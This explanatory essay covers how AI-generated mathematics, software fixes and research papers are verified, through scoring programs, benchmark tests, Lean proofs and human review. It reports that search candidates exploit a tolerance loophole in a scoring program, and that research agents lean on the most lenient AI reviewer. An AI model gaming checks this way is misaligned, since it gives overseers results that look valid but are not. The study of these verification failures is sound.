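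This worked because the program treats distances as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is one billionth and four corners lie within a tenth of a billionth of each other, their distances from any other corner differ by at most a tenth of a billionth. The polygon therefore passes the program's check without answering the geometrical question.

The loop makes such a loophole more damaging than it would be in a single round of selection. A candidate that exploits it gets a high score, enters the database and becomes a model for later candidates. Most of the search may soon be spent refining ways to exploit the loophole.

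Tao and his colleagues had to work hard to write scoring programs without loopholes. One remedy is to calculate with exact numbers, and another is to use interval arithmetic. In interval arithmetic, the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and gives credit only for what holds across the whole range. Both methods make the scoring program stricter without making it better at finding polygons. But someone first has to notice that a high-scoring answer is worthless. This is easy when corners are piled on top of one another, but may be hard in a less visual problem.

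### Tests that reject correct programs

Program tests are also a proxy for what someone wanted the program to do. They can accept incorrect programs, as HumanEval's tests did, and reject correct ones for reasons unrelated to their quality.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. The verifier then runs tests, including ones the developers wrote for their own fix. These tests give the verifier information that the generator lacks, which usually makes a verifier better, but here some of that information concerns incidental choices the developers made.

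In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required solutions to match details of the developers' own code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never gave, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail by choosing another name.

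The 59.4% applies to problems that were hard for models, so flawed tests are less common in the benchmark as a whole. The audit found 82 problems with flawed tests, which is at least 16% of the 500. OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models compete on the benchmark, but anyone can confirm a mismatch like the missing name by comparing the problem description with the tests. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and again found tests that rejected correct solutions.

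After a false rejection, a generator usually just needs more attempts. But the test for `get_annotation` rejects every correct program that uses a different name, and a generator might not produce the required name even in a thousand attempts. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether a verifier ever rejects every correct solution to a problem in practice, and this test comes close to doing so.

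Such tests also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can reproduce the function name, while an equally capable model that has only the description is likely to fail.

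## Research and software where acceptance needs judgment

A test that accepts only one function name is stricter than the software's users needed. Most research questions and software requests instead leave out some of what a good answer must do, so whoever accepts or rejects the answer has to supply the missing requirements. For this kind of work, whether a verifier "matches" its generator depends mainly on whether the two have the same information about the case, and the verifier often needs more.

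### What a verifier has to know

A verifier of research needs to know what other people have already found. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, which was useful but not new mathematics.

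The verifier also needs to know what the person asking the question wanted. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's correct solution to problem 75 on Bloom's site, a question about infinite networks. The site had copied the question accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then noticed that Erdős had misstated it there, so the model had solved a problem he did not mean to pose.

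A software change has to fit a project that the request barely describes. The research organisation METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review changes written by AI. METR reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the maintainers rejected some changes that passed the tests but broke other code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that requests in such projects often follow long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The written request leaves out much of what those people knew.

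Someone has to judge whether a result would matter if it were true. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a paper on controlling language models' personality traits. In a like-for-like test, the agent's preferred method worked no better than a rival. The expert who reviewed the paper could not see why the method mattered.

A more capable verifier with the same documents could still have missed the first three faults. Someone less capable than the generator can catch them with the right information. For example, a client who cannot program still knows what the program was for. The difficulty of judging importance is harder to attribute to missing facts alone, because importance also depends on what other researchers will be able to do with the result.

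### From 700 open problems to four new answers

Aletheia is a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Feng and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, ran it on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. The team could not have read 700 attempted solutions, so the agent's own verifier, which judges proofs in ordinary language, selected the ones people would see. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists, then cut the list to 27, which specialists examined closely.

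| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier kept | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 212 answers the verifier accepted, 137 were fundamentally wrong, and the team could not clearly mark another 12 as right or wrong. The remaining 63 were technically correct, which is about 32% of the 200 answers the team could mark.

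Nobody checked the 488 problems for which the verifier kept no answer, so its true positive rate (TPR) is unknown. We can still calculate an upper limit on the ratio of TPR to the false positive rate (FPR) by treating each problem as one candidate and leaving out the 12 unclear ones. If the verifier rejected no correct answer, its TPR was 100% and it accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, an FPR of 22%, so the ratio was about 4.6. Any correct answer it rejected would make the ratio lower. If only the 13 answers to the intended question count as correct, the ratio is at most 3.6.

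That is weak compared with a proof checker, but the verifier still cut the mathematicians' reading by 70%. This worked because people checked everything it accepted.

#### Correct answers to the wrong question

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 interpreted the problem in a way that Erdős had not intended, which often made it trivial. In some cases Erdős or the website had stated the problem wrongly. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one, because nobody had given it the conventions that Bloom's site uses. Supplying them might have prevented many of the errors.

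#### Correct answers that were not new

In five of the 13 remaining answers, Aletheia pointed to solutions already in print. In four others, it seems to have worked out an already published solution itself, although it may have absorbed the idea in training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

The experts' hardest task was searching for earlier solutions. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside readers found more relevant literature. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey from July 2026, still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight old ones.

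Formal proof would not have helped, because Lean's kernel cannot detect that a problem has appeared before. For problem 397, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro independently found the same counterexample as Aletheia, and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized the proof in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that the problem came from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

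The team's experts thought that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. One of the four, the solution to problem 1051, led to a paper after people and AI systems generalised it.

Even correctness was partly a matter of opinion. Five mathematicians graded the first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought the model's appeal to "standard" theorems was not rigorous enough to justify an important step. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a solution from a different run.

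Google DeepMind was reporting on its own system, which is normally a reason for caution, but it also published its failures, at Terence Tao's suggestion, and released the unedited outputs. Without the failure figures, readers would have known about the four successes but not about the 137 wrong answers that people had to read.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and possibly consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

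OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct results that it thought minor. Andrew Sutherland, who checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof, has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

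#### Results with a Lean proof

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers still have to check that the formal statement is the right one and that the manuscript makes the same argument as the code.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows why the manuscript needs a separate check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the kernel's check of the Lean proof does not verify the written proof that people read.

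#### Results without one

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the collection's computer science papers, quotes a warning from the collection's introduction that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean's kernel would have rejected a faithful translation of the argument with the sign error.

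Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts.

Hardly anyone could have read much of the collection in a day, so three withdrawals out of 722 can't be used to estimate the error rate. Sutherland expects most results to turn out correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones. No one appears to have published a systematic review of them.

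#### Whether anybody can use them

So far, mathematicians have mostly commented on individual papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

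Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about the results, and it labeled at least one a serious hallucination. This is poor evidence that the result is wrong, because Zhou and colleagues found that LLM judges reject more correct answers as problems get harder, and these problems are far harder than any they tested.

Some mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed certain questions in the collection. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s enquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, nobody had wanted answers to these questions before the model produced them, so someone needs to check whether each question matters as well as whether its proof is correct.

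Later in October, OpenAI took a different approach to a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. The delay spares other experts from reading a faulty proof, but it also keeps them from helping to find any errors.

### Cheap ideas and scarce checkers

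Terence Tao has argued that AI has made research ideas easy to produce, and that the capacity to check them is now scarce. The Erdős study supports his argument. Aletheia worked through 700 problems in a week, but the team then needed specialists, outside experts and the public to establish which answers were correct and new.

First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, also suggests how much work expert review takes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without it. For a later round, the organisers paid experts to grade the answers and brought the graders to Harvard for two days. Scientific American notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, and quotes a mathematician who called grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task".

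The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 by a group of mathematicians and other scholars and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, raises similar concerns. It warns that AI systems can write wrong arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs, and that this puts growing pressure on peer review. It adds that models often fail to credit the work they draw on, and that companies announce results before anyone can evaluate them. It also warns that researchers may choose questions because AI can answer them rather than because they are important.

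Formal checking could remove much of this burden, as it did for the Riemann Hypothesis proof. If the 42% figure applies to OpenAI's 372 families, experts do not need to check the logic of about 156 main results and can concentrate on the other 216 or so. The declaration recommends formal verification "when appropriate", along with human descriptions of the central arguments.

This reply is convincing for correctness, provided that people check the formal statements, but not for significance. Experts still have to decide which of the 156 results are new and worth studying, because a kernel returns the same output for all of them.

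Novelty can be hard to judge even for a result that deserves attention. In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reports that a key step in one of the advances combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Seeing how the result related to earlier work took someone who knew those papers, and fewer people know any given pair of papers than can run the proof checker Lean.

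### Research papers judged by people who had done the work

Research on AI has no proof-checking kernel to confirm even that its conclusions are correct. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do this research by giving them the central question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors then reviewed the agent's attempt as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference. They were far better informed than the agent, because they had spent months on the same question and knew what they had found.

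The study used two papers, one on personality traits in language models and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and further money for experiments. It handled nearly all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

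#### The agents' own reviewers

The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. One was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments.

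An outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on its verdict. Choosing the most lenient of several reviewers has the same effect as lowering a verifier's cut-off, because a bad paper then needs approval from only one of them.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. They explain that their evidence can't establish this because both papers under review were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To measure the reviewer's true positive rate (TPR), they would need to include papers that deserve acceptance.

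#### Biased reviewers and random ones

The human reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results, but two questions are too few to show how agents would do on AI research in general.

Anonymous peer review avoids these biases, but its decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that each one accepted. If each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers, they agree on only about 12 or 13 of those acceptances, compared with about six if they chose at random.

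A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. If reviewers accept 10% of bad papers, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A single acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the number of rejections.

### Code that passes the tests

METR's study of maintainers measured how often tests accept code that the people in charge of a project would reject. It used SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems that OpenAI audited in 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. As verifiers, the maintainers had much more information about their projects than the tests contain.

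The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these again. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes for arbitrary reasons as often as they reject good human ones.

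Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who wants a quick repair might accept such code, while a maintainer who must look after it for years has reason not to. The tests' false positive rate therefore depends on whose standard of correctness is used.

METR found that the tests rejected a valid change for only one problem in a small sample of 27. OpenAI found such errors far more often in its audit, but it had picked problems that models often failed.

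The study probably understates what the models could contribute in practice, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and newer models may do better.

### Review when output grows faster than reviewers

The maintainers in METR's study had time to look at every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

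After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same programmer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. The company kept up by eventually letting AI review and approve some changes without human reviewers, rather than by having people review faster.

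AI changes went into the company's code as often as other changes did, but this doesn't show that they were equally good. Reviewers decide which changes to accept, and the company was changing its reviewers at the time. Programmers may also have given AI different kinds of work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same pattern in public projects by 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so much of it may reflect who uses AI most heavily. The rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

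The two studies can show that human review became less common as AI output grew, but not how many bad changes got through as a result. To measure that, a company would have to assign similar changes at random to human review, AI review or both, and count the faults that appeared later, which neither study did.
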